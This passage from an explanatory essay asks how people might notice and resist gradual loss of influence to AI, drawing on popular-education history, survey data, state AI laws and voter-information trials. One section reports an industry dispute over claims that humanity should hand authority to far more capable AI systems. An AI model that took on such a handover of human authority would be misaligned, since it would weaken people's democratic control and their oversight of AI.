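Some invented probabilities show why someone might put bargaining power first. Suppose people can get a remedy only if they notice their loss of influence, understand its causes, coordinate a response, and have enough bargaining power to make the government act. If the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a remedy is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000.

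| Change | Noticing | Understanding | Coordination | Bargaining power | Chance of a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Noticing becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Bargaining power triples | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| Noticing becomes certain and coordination doubles as a result | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Bargaining power triples and noticing improves as a result | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.024 |

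Making it certain that people notice adds 0.004 to the chance of a remedy, while tripling bargaining power adds 0.012. On these figures, working on bargaining power is better unless it costs more than three times as much. This is because the chance that people notice starts at 0.6 and cannot even double, while bargaining power is low enough to triple. Tripling coordination to 0.6 would also raise the chance of a remedy to 0.018. As with the leaflets and the bus, the answer depends on how far each condition is already met, so someone who thought people already had a good deal of bargaining power would get a different answer.

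The first three rows of the table also assume that improving one step leaves the others unchanged, which Gaventa's work gives reason to doubt. If people with more power see their situation more clearly, raising bargaining power also improves noticing, as in the last row. But better noticing could improve coordination if a public announcement lets people count on one another, as it did for the messy diners. As the fourth row shows, this could be enough to make improving noticing more effective than tripling bargaining power alone.

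Some remedies also don't need every step, although multiplying the steps assumes they do. A union that wants human sign-off only to save jobs can skip the first two. And a step can partly succeed. A government may make a small concession to a movement with a little bargaining power, and that concession may help the movement win the next one.

Supporters of starting with understanding can object that the chain also leaves out time. Suppose bargaining power starts at 0.1 and halves every five years while the other chances stay the same. People who act now have a 0.006 chance of getting a remedy. If they don't notice the problem and act until year five, the chance is 0.003, and by year ten it is 0.0015. Noticing the problem now instead of in year ten would therefore make success four times as likely, a bigger improvement than tripling bargaining power in year ten.

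This is a good reply if people who notice sooner also act sooner. People may find it harder to notice in the early years, when most still have their jobs and there are fewer visible signs of lost influence. A campaign in those years might spend a lot of money to persuade relatively few people.

Slowing the decline would also give people more time. If bargaining power halved every ten years instead of every five, people who acted in year ten would have a 0.003 chance, the same as acting in year five under the faster decline. Somebody would have to see the value of slowing it, but their reason need not involve AI. Unions, for example, already campaign for stronger strike rights.

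## The case that understanding grows through organizing

A union that campaigns for stronger strike rights is trying to gain bargaining power. Its members also learn from the campaign who opposes them, which politicians return their calls and what their employer fears. Some teachers and organizers conclude that people build understanding and power through the same activity, so it is a mistake to ask which comes first.

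The insurer's claims handlers show how this might work. They meet to complain about a new rota, compare notes, and find that each of them is getting fewer cases. They ask the manager where the missing cases go, and he won't say. So they stop correcting the AI system's mistakes, a chore that nobody had thought important, and within a week he gives them the figures. They now know how much of their work the system has taken over, which they could have read in a leaflet. They have also learned that the company still needs their corrections, which they probably couldn't have found out that way.

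If this is typical, it offers a way out of the trap Gaventa described in a coal valley, where people who kept losing stopped believing they could win. But the evidence that organizing is the only way to build understanding is much weaker than the evidence that it is a good way.

### Freire's reading lessons

In the early 1960s, when Brazil barred illiterate people from voting, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire developed a method of teaching adults to read. In the method's best-known trial, in the north-eastern town of Angicos in 1963, about 300 people took roughly 40 hours of classes. The method is a form of popular education, in which people analyse their own conditions together to change them.

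Freire's team began by visiting a community and listening for words that people used often and cared about. They picked a short list of these "generative words" that together covered the sounds of Portuguese. One was *tijolo*, meaning brick. The learners would discuss a picture of a building site, perhaps asking why people who built houses could not afford one. The coordinator then split the word into *ti-jo-lo* and showed the syllables related to each part, such as *ta-te-ti-to-tu*. The learners could combine these syllables into words that nobody had taught them, including *luta*, or struggle.

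In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, which he wrote in exile in the late 1960s, Freire compared ordinary schooling to banking, because the teacher deposits facts and the pupils store them. He preferred "problem-posing" teaching, in which teacher and pupils investigate a situation together. The book describes a discussion among tenement residents in Santiago, Chile. An educator who had planned to discuss alcoholism showed them a picture of a drunk man walking past three young men on a corner. The residents said the drunk was the only useful person there, because he had worked all day for low wages and was worried about his family. They said he drank, as they did.

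Freire's aim was *conscientização*, or "conscientization", which means learning to see social, political and economic contradictions and acting against oppression. Someone who understood her situation perfectly but did nothing about it would not qualify. Because the definition includes action, it is not evidence that ordinary understanding comes with action.

The military government that took power in 1964 jailed Freire and cancelled the national programme he had planned. Evidence about Angicos comes largely from people who ran or supported the classes, and it does not show what the learners would have done if they had not attended.

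### The schools on Johns Island

A reading requirement also kept many Black people from voting in South Carolina. In August 1954, Esau Jenkins, a farmer and businessman from Johns Island, went to a workshop at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which trained poor and working people and, later, civil rights activists. He told the workshop that the island needed teachers for an adult reading and citizenship class, according to the National Park Service's *The Progressive Club of Johns Island*. Septima Clark, a schoolteacher whom South Carolina fired for belonging to the NAACP, developed the curriculum.

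The first Citizenship School opened in January 1957, behind a grocery store that hid it from white officials. Its teacher was Clark's cousin Bernice Robinson, a beautician. According to *Sea Islands*, the organizers chose her because she respected the islanders and would not judge them, since she had never taught. She began by asking her students what they wanted to learn and planned her lessons around their answers. The class met two nights a week for six weeks, and eight of the fourteen students then registered to vote, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Remembering Individuals, Remembering Communities*.

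Teaching reading was partly a cover for the schools' other lessons, which included community leadership, practical politics and tactics of resistance, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. Local leaders soon started classes on neighbouring islands. When Tennessee tried to shut Highlander down, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organization, took over the programme to keep it alive. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that nearly 200 schools opened in 1964 alone, and that nearly 900 had opened by 1970.

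It is much harder to say how many people registered because of the Citizenship Schools. Cooperative Grocer's *The Co-op that Changed the South* reports that 10,000 people trained as Citizenship School teachers between 1962 and 1966, and that 700,000 Black voters registered across the South in the same years. If every class had done as well as Robinson's, those registrations would have taken 87,500 classes, or nearly nine per teacher. That is possible, but other campaigns were also registering voters, and from 1965 the Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests in much of the South, so many people no longer needed a class. *Black Empowerment and Whites' Counter-Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2022) shows that registration rose more in counties with larger Black populations that were covered by the Act's special provisions, and that white registration rose more there too.

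There seems to be no published estimate that separates the schools' effect from the rest. Robinson's eight registrations have no comparison group either, and people who give up two evenings a week to qualify to vote are unusually keen. Still, someone who couldn't read would not have passed a reading test through keenness alone, so the classes probably made a difference to at least some of the students.

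The choice of Robinson as teacher fits poorly with the idea that neither power nor understanding comes first. StudySC's *Bernice Robinson* points out that she worked for herself, so she could do civil rights work without fearing economic retaliation from white people. Clark had no such protection and lost her job. It evidently helped that no white employer could fire Robinson, and she had that independence before she taught the first lesson.

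### Taking turns to testify

In 1968, women in New York's new women's liberation groups began a practice they called consciousness-raising. Kathie Sarachild, one of its originators, presented a programme for it at a national conference that November. The women chose a question, and each answered it in turn from her own life. Then they compared the answers and looked for a common cause.

Suppose a group of women discusses who does the housework. One says her husband is lazy, and another blames her own poor planning. By the tenth similar story, neither explanation seems sufficient, and the women start to ask why the work falls to wives in all ten homes. Because everyone has heard every answer, they all know that the others know the experience is shared, which makes it easier to act together.

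Action sometimes followed quickly. Carol Hanisch, another member, traced the September 1968 Miss America protest to a meeting where women took turns describing how the pageant had made them feel. The next year, a group called Redstockings used the method in public when women in New York testified about their own illegal abortions.

Evidence for what these groups achieved is mostly testimony of this kind, and many of their members were friends with similar backgrounds. Meetings are also a poor way to find the cause of a problem, though they are a good way to find out that it is shared. Ten translators who compare their falling incomes will learn that none of them is simply having a bad year, but they may conclude that AI is the cause when a recession is partly responsible. Hearing from more translators won't settle the question. They need other evidence, such as figures on how much their former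 clients now spend on translation.

The best-known criticism came from within the movement. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970, Jo Freeman argued that groups that refused to have leaders had them anyway. A few friends would settle things between meetings, and the other members could neither see how this happened nor vote them out. Freeman thought unstructured groups were good at getting women to talk about their lives but bad at getting much else done. She recommended giving named people specific tasks, making them answer to the group, rotating the jobs and sharing information widely.

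Hidden leaders could affect what a group believes as well as what it does. If the same few friends always sum up the discussion, the "shared cause" may be the one they already had in mind.

### Neutral learning or union strategy

People in worker education argued openly about this. Albert Mansbridge founded the Workers' Educational Association in Britain in 1903 to bring university-level teaching to working people. R. H. Tawney began teaching its tutorial classes in 1908, each with about thirty students who committed to three years of study. A typical evening consisted of an hour's lecture and an hour's discussion, and students wrote regular essays. The association belonged to no party and wanted workers to hear competing views and make up their own minds.

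Its critics in Britain's labour colleges thought this neutrality was false. They said universities taught economics from the employers' side without noticing, and that workers needed classes under their own control. Brookwood Labor College, which opened in New York State in 1921, was closer to the critics' view. It trained union members as organizers, so they studied public speaking alongside labour history and economics, and they toured with plays about labour disputes.

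Both approaches depended on outside funding. The association took public grants, which critics thought gave it a reason to avoid offending the government. Brookwood relied partly on unions, but their backing did not leave it free to teach what it liked. In 1928, after people at the college had criticized the American Federation of Labor's cautious policies, the federation's leaders told member unions to stop supporting Brookwood. The college closed in 1937.

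The dispute has practical consequences for people trying to understand what AI is doing to their jobs. A class that hears several explanations is more likely to find the right one, but it may never act on it. A union school will act, but it may be reluctant to consider explanations that the union finds inconvenient. A union could hire an independent researcher and then hold its own meeting about the results, although it would have to be willing to publish findings it disliked.

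### Women's groups in India

The best causal evidence comes from groups that were not formed to teach politics. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, an organization called Pradan sets up self-help groups of 10 to 20 women from the same village, who save together and lend to one another. Almost all members say they joined for access to money, but they meet regularly, often weekly, and tend to talk about other things once they have dealt with the loans.

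Pradan worked only in villages its staff could reach in a day, usually within about 30 kilometres of a field office. *Strength in Numbers* (Prillaman 2017) treated that limit as a natural experiment and compared 76 villages that had groups with 76 similar villages beyond it. The last two columns of the table give differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Women in villages without groups | Difference for group members | Difference for all women in group villages |
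|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a village assembly | 21% | +16 | +7 |
| Applied to the village council for services | 9% | +11 | +4 |
| Attended a campaign event | 6% | +6 | −5 |
| Voted in the last council election | 95% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Knew how many days of work the national jobs scheme allows | 17% | +15 | +18 |

The figures for members may be too high, because women who join groups may already be more outgoing than their neighbours. Prillaman therefore went back to some of the villages and surveyed women chosen at random, whether or not they had joined. Assembly attendance was still about 7 points higher. Roughly two in five women belonged to a group, so if the groups affected only their members, the gain per member was about 17 points, close to the original estimate.

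Other rows are less reassuring. The difference in campaign attendance changes sign between the two comparisons. Knowledge of the jobs scheme rose more among all women than among members, which is odd if only members benefited. Either members told their neighbours or the villages differed in other ways. Prillaman reports that the second comparison was less well balanced on traits such as education and caste. The result for assemblies is the most convincing because it holds in both comparisons.

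*Can the Poor Be Organized?* (Desai, Joshi and Olofsgård, 2014) reports a randomized trial in a poor district of Rajasthan, where the Self-Employed Women's Association started groups in 32 villages, with 48 others as controls. Because the villages were chosen at random, the association's own preferences about where to work could not bias the comparison. After two years, women in the group villages were about 50 percent more likely than women in the control villages to know where to report a problem with the water supply, and about 50 percent more likely to have complained to an official. They also reported better water, but their incomes and voting did not change.

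The researchers later had women in 14 of the villages play a game. In each round, every player got 20 rupees and could secretly put some of it into a common pool. If the pool was big enough, the researchers doubled it and shared it equally. Otherwise, they kept it. Women from the group villages cooperated more, including those who had never joined a group.

Bringing people together does not always work. Desai and colleagues also review programmes that give villages money for a project and require residents to help run it. Studies found no effect on local politics or women's empowerment in Sierra Leone, and none on social capital in eastern Congo. A committee that manages one project may have little reason to continue after the project ends, whereas villages with Pradan groups had had them for six years on average.

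This evidence doesn't show how knowledge and action affect each other within a group. Members knew more and did more, which would happen if organizing builds both together. It would also happen if meetings simply passed on facts that then led women to act. Prillaman found that members whose groups had petitioned the village council were more likely to attend assemblies. So were members who met outside the group for political reasons, but meeting socially made no difference. That suggests acting together matters, though women who were already active may have started the petitions.

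An experiment in Zambia separated the effect of civic information from the effect of confidence. In *Reducing Gender Gaps in Political Participation with Efficacy Promotion*, McClendon, Sperber and Kaaba (2025) gave 775 young adults in cities one of two civics courses over WhatsApp before the 2021 elections. Both courses contained the same information, but one added messages meant to make people feel capable of acting effectively. Only the course with these messages significantly narrowed the gap between young men's and young women's political participation.

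This result is evidence that facts alone are not enough. It is also evidence against the claim that people must organize to gain confidence, because these women took the course privately on their phones. However, young women in Zambia face fewer restrictions in cities than in villages, and the study measured participation only up to and just after the elections. A woman in Madhya Pradesh who needs her family's permission to leave the village may get more help from nine friends who will walk to the assembly with her than from an encouraging message.

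### What the members did not learn

The groups Prillaman studied had little effect on women's general beliefs about gender, although members were more likely to say that women have the same political rights as men. Some groups also took part in a gender consciousness-raising programme. *The Patriarchal Political Order* (Prillaman, 2023) compares 74 villages whose groups had the programme with 74 whose groups did not. The programme made collective action more likely. But Alice Evans, who studies the history of gender, points out in *“The Patriarchal Political Order” by Sole Prillaman (Review)* that the women who took it were no more likely to endorse gender equality.

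So the women learned that others shared their problems and how to make a claim on the council, but they did not adopt a new account of why men held power. This seriously limits what organizing can teach people about gradual disempowerment, which has causes well beyond any one workplace. Claims handlers might learn how to win a rule requiring human sign-off and still not know that disempowerment was also happening in tax policy.

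The programme also had a drawback. Women who took it were more likely to report that their husbands had humiliated them in public. Chowdhury (2025), in a review of *The Patriarchal Political Order*, suggests that the women may have become more willing to report humiliation, in which case the reports would overstate the increase. Prillaman sees conflict as part of the process and argues that women withstand it through their collective strength.

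Evans accepts the data but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She thinks women who depend on men for an income will remain vulnerable however well they organize, and asks why parts of rural India with many self-help groups have not changed more. She argues that activism works much better when economic growth is also creating jobs for women. Prillaman can reply that participation doubled without any clear rise in income. But attending an assembly gives women only modest power, and the husbands' response suggests that women without their own money find it harder to ask for more.

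### Who starts the group, and what it can withhold

Prillaman thinks outsiders usually have to start this kind of collective action, which raises the question of whether they also supply the conclusions. The sociologist Peter Berger objected in *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974) that consciousness-raising assumes ordinary people do not understand their own lives and need their betters to explain them. Freire's team did choose the words and pictures, but his best defence is the evening in Santiago when the residents rejected the lesson and the educator learned something. An organization that invites people to a meeting so that they can "discover" that AI is disempowering them is running an information campaign, and should expect the same results as other information campaigns.

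Organizing can also be slow to spread. It took 13 years for the Citizenship Schools to grow to 900 schools, and a company can replace a department much faster. Chowdhury adds that the political effects of the Indian groups seem largely confined to the village. Governments can speed up growth, and India's promotion of self-help groups has reached more than 75 million women. But governments are less likely to pay for groups that threaten them, as Freire and Highlander both found.

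Most of these traditions also relied on someone needing their members. Jenkins wanted his neighbours to register because candidates need votes, and Brookwood trained people to lead strikes because employers need workers. If the insurer buys an AI system that makes no mistakes worth correcting, the handlers can still hold the same meeting and refuse the same chore, but the manager will have no reason to respond.

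This is a reason to organize early, while the company still needs the corrections. In that year or two, the handlers could win a contract or a law that binds the company after it stops needing them, though they would then depend on a court or regulator to enforce it.

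## Whether the public already notices losing influence to AI

The claims handlers had all noticed their lighter caseloads before they compared notes. If the wider public is in the same position, a campaign to alert people to AI would mostly tell them what they already know. Surveys show that people are worried about AI and that many distrust those in charge of it. But pollsters have rarely asked whether ordinary people are losing influence over governments and companies, so nobody knows how many have noticed a loss of influence.

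### What pollsters have asked

The table gives some recent American poll results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the result from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. The Pew Research Center's figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked the last question in the table twice.

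| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |
| Pew, June 2026, 3,488 adults | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 71% fewer (64% in 2024) |
| Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | How much control do you have in whether AI is used in your life? | 57% not too much or none |
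| Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | Would you like more control over how AI is used in your life? | 61% yes (55% in 2024) |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, 1,397 adults | Do those leading AI development represent your interests? | 47% do not (37% in April 2025) |

The first two questions measure worry about speed and jobs. Someone who expects AI to take jobs may be worried about paying the rent, and may never have considered that strikes could become less effective when employers need fewer workers.

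Pew's questions about control seem more relevant, but they are about AI in a person's own life. A man who cannot turn off the AI summaries in his search engine and a woman whose landlord uses AI to reject her application both have little control over AI. They might give Pew the same answer, even though only the woman has run into an institution's power over her.

"Human control" is also ambiguous. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). But an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly is under human control, even if the owner uses it to replace every claims handler they employ.

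Quinnipiac's question about whether AI's leaders represent people's interests comes closest to measuring perceived influence. The share who think they do stayed at 5%, while the share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%. So the rise in distrust seems to come mainly from people forming an opinion for the first time. Still, people can believe that AI's leaders don't represent them and also that their votes count as much as ever.

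Questions about trust in government have another weakness as a measure of lasting loss of influence, because the answers probably depend partly on who is president. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 2024, that share had fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and many respondents were probably judging the president.

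British surveys come a little closer to the subject. In an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly in public services (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). A survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI (*Public support independent AI regulation*, CIR Magazine).

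That fear is about whom the government serves, which is much of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The poll result may still overstate what people had noticed for themselves, because people readily agree with a fear that a pollster puts to them. It also doesn't show that they think things are getting worse. A Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), did ask whether AI would lead to "a very large deterioration of democracy". But someone worried about faked videos of politicians could say yes without thinking that voters were losing any power.

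### How well people understand AI

Noticing is the first part of collective epistemic capacity, and some evidence suggests that the second part, understanding, is weaker. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Respondents were not chosen at random (a nonprobability sample), so the survey's percentages are less reliable than Pew's. Of those surveyed, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%, about what guessing would get if everyone had to choose an answer. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

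This is a warning about confidence, but it has little bearing on disempowerment, because a translator who misunderstands how a language model works can still be right about why her clients have left.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey, 55% of US adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically as AI advances, and only 15% were confident. So the worry that motivates the case for understanding is already common.

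### What followed from the worry

States have passed laws on AI safety, but it is hard to show that public concern caused them. According to McClain and Park, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52%. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. A year later, with concern no higher, he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

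New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The final version allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million in the version legislators passed in June. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

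In California, then, the bill changed more than public opinion did. Some companies had also come to support this kind of law. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and still supported some state legislation. If the public and a leading company both want a law, its passage doesn't show which of them the legislators were listening to. Gilens calls this problem "democracy by coincidence".

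These laws also deal with safety and do very little to stop people from losing influence to AI. For example, an insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI breaks none of them.

People have had a more direct effect on data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Nearly everyone took part in both surveys, and the rise was just as large among those people, so individuals had changed their minds. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance, so people seem to have turned against local data centers without turning further against AI.

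Their reasons are mostly local too. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to an AI data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use.

In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center, after residents packed public meetings to object. The residents could win without a theory of disempowerment because the council had the power to refuse something the developer wanted, a connection to the city's water. The developer then switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and continued to pursue the project on the same site, which remained outside the city limits.

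AI companies and investors have put money into politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI regulation. This spending is the step from corporate wealth to political influence in the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The size of the spending also suggests that the companies still think elections can hurt them.

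Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterms. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so someone who wanted to vote on AI had no obvious party to choose. After the Democrats won, Reuters reported that investors feared slower data center construction, but this doesn't show why people voted as they did.

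### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Later that month, the national press covered a dispute among AI companies about people losing influence to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Rivals had already objected to such ideas without naming the company. Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

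Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

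All three executives said they wanted people to stay in control. That is easy to say about a single, deliberate handover, but gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of tasks of the second kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Few people would call that a surrender of free will, but it changes how much the company needs its programmers. Amodei did accept that deployment might have to slow or stop where automation threatened severe job disruption, which partly answers this concern.

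Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called the expectation that people will step aside a "silent consensus", and told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, but if he is right, the row helped publicize a view that insiders had mostly discussed among themselves. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a public backlash, which suggests they think public opinion can still hurt them.

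### What each side can claim, and what to ask next

Those who would start with understanding can fairly say that worrying about AI is different from noticing a loss of influence, and that the executives' argument was about a more visible version of the problem. Those who put bargaining power first can reply that most Americans have wanted more regulation than they are getting. Even after California and New York had passed their laws, 68% of respondents in last summer's Annenberg survey said the government had done too little. Supporters of organizing can point to Tucson, where people who turned up together won a vote, although nobody seems to have measured whether they understood AI any better afterwards.

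In Pew's *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026), 69% of US adults said in June 2026 that social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. Pollsters could ask the same question about AI companies, but people may resent a company's power without feeling that they have lost any themselves. It would be more informative to ask, "Compared with five years ago, do people like you have more influence over what the government and large employers do, less, or about the same?" Anyone who answered "less" could then explain why in their own words, so that the pollster did not suggest AI as the reason.

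A single survey showing that people feel they lack influence would be weak evidence that they notice losing it to AI. The American National Election Studies have asked since the 1950s whether people like the respondent have any say in what the government does, and the share who felt they had none rose markedly long before modern AI. Tracking the share of people who blame AI for their loss of influence would be more useful, especially if compared with a separate measure of bargaining power, such as labour's share of national income.

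Suppose that measure fell for five years. If the share of people who said they had lost influence because of AI stayed at 10%, noticing would seem to be the missing step, though Gaventa might answer that powerlessness kept people from noticing. If the share rose to 60% and governments did no more than before, noticing would not have been enough. Pollsters who interviewed the same people each year could also see whether those who joined a union or a local campaign had noticed the loss before or after they joined.

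## Whether information about politicians changes how people vote

If people blamed AI for their loss of influence, the easiest response for most of them would be to vote differently. Nobody seems to have tested whether information about disempowerment changes votes, but political scientists have run many trials that gave voters information about politicians, such as how much money a mayor misspent. In a set of six coordinated trials, giving voters this kind of information shortly before an election had no detectable effect on how they voted. Some other campaigns changed votes, and the more successful ones either reached a large share of voters at once or started years before the election.

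### From a leaflet to a vote

Suppose volunteers deliver leaflets showing that the mayor misspent a quarter of a fund meant for the poor. For a leaflet to lose the mayor a vote, a resident must receive it, understand it and believe it. She must then think worse of the mayor, care enough about misspending for it to affect her choice, and vote accordingly. If 70% of the residents who reached each step got through it, only about 12% would get through all six, and some of those would have opposed the mayor anyway.

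In real campaigns, most people may not even remember receiving the information. Before Mexico's 2015 municipal elections, researchers and Borde Político, an organization that promotes open government, delivered leaflets much like these. *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of households that had received one. In the weeks after the election, only about a third of respondents remembered the leaflet, and about a fifth could pick out its subject from four options. Even these figures are a little high, because 9% of people in areas without leaflets also said they remembered getting one.

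### Metaketa I

A single trial can mislead, partly because researchers are more likely to publish a trial that finds an effect. Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), a research network, tried to avoid this with a project called Metaketa I. Seven teams agreed on their question, measurements and analysis before collecting any data, and promised to publish whatever they found.

Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) report the combined results in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. The teams planned seven trials in six countries, but practical problems prevented the one in India, on politicians' criminal records. The other six were in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, which had two. In each, the team gave some voters accurate, non-partisan information within two months of an election, and gave others none. Voters received it privately, by flyer, text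 message or video. Subjects included legislators' attendance in Benin, irregular spending in Brazil and the quality of public services in Burkina Faso.

The same fact can please one voter and disappoint another, so the teams sorted voters by what they already believed. They counted information as good news if it was better than the voter expected, or if it confirmed an already high opinion. Everything else was bad news. In Benin, for example, the team asked voters how much their representative took part in parliamentary sessions compared with other members. Suppose the true answer was "a little more". That was good news for a voter who had guessed "a little less", and bad news for her neighbour who had guessed "much more". (The Mexican team had no earlier survey, so it classified the news by the politician's record alone.)

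The combined data contained 24,007 observations. Good news raised the incumbent's vote share by an estimated 0.62 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19). Contrary to expectation, bad news also raised it, by an estimated 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The information had no clear overall effect on turnout either.

A trial can also miss an effect that is too small for it to detect. Dunning and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that changed about 5 of every 100 votes, or 4 of every 100 decisions about whether to vote. They could therefore miss a campaign that changed 2 votes in 100, which is enough to decide a close election. But the intervals make it unlikely that bad news reduced support for incumbents by much more than 3 percentage points on average.

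To check the result, the researchers also analysed the data in 18,886 slightly different ways, and the effect on votes was statistically significant in fewer than 1% of them. The missing Indian trial probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, because the effect in India would have had to be at least 17.2 points for the average effect of good news to become significant.

Voters had plenty to learn, because their expectations had almost no relationship to politicians' actual records (a correlation of 0.05). Yet the information made no detectable difference to how honest or hard-working they thought their politicians were, which probably helps explain why it didn't change their votes. In some of the trials, many people had trouble understanding the information.

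The campaigns in Metaketa I hardly changed what people believed. The study is therefore weak evidence that informed people lack power, and much better evidence that giving people facts is a poor way to inform them.

### Reaching most voters at once

Dunning and colleagues accept that much larger campaigns might work. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues tested such a campaign across 128 Mexican municipalities in 2018. In the week before the municipal elections, Borde Político bought 26-second Facebook ads giving the share of local spending in which federal auditors had found irregularities. The researchers divided each municipality into areas of similar size and chose at random whether the ads would target four-fifths of its areas, one-fifth, or none.

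The table covers municipalities where the audit was clean or nearly so, which Williamson defines in *How non-partisan social media ad campaigns can improve electoral accountability* as irregularities in less than 0.7% of spending. Each figure is the change in the vote share of the mayor's party, in percentage points, compared with municipalities that had no ads.

| Area | Ads targeted 80% of the municipality's voters | Ads targeted 20% |
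|---|---|---|
| Targeted | +7.9 | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Not targeted | +7.8 | +0.9 (not statistically significant) |

When the ads targeted most of a municipality, the effect was about as large in the areas they skipped. So people must have passed the news on, unless Facebook showed the ads in the wrong places. Enríquez and colleagues calculate that Facebook would have had to misplace at least two-thirds of the ads to produce this result, and they find little evidence that it did.

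Viewers alone are very unlikely to have produced the change, because only about 15% of adults in targeted areas watched even three seconds of an ad. If they had, the ads would have needed to win over about 35% of the viewers who did not already support the mayor's party, far more than persuasion campaigns usually do. The effect was larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends with each other, which also suggests that people talked about the ads. They may have been more willing to act on information they expected their neighbours to have too.

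The advantage of wide coverage is likely but not certain. The researchers simulated 5,000 random reassignments of the ads to see what chance alone could produce. In about 6% of these simulations, the gap between the two figures for targeted areas was larger than the real one.

The larger limitation is that the ads mostly helped parties already in office. Where the audit results were bad, the mayor's party lost 2.4 points in targeted areas, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

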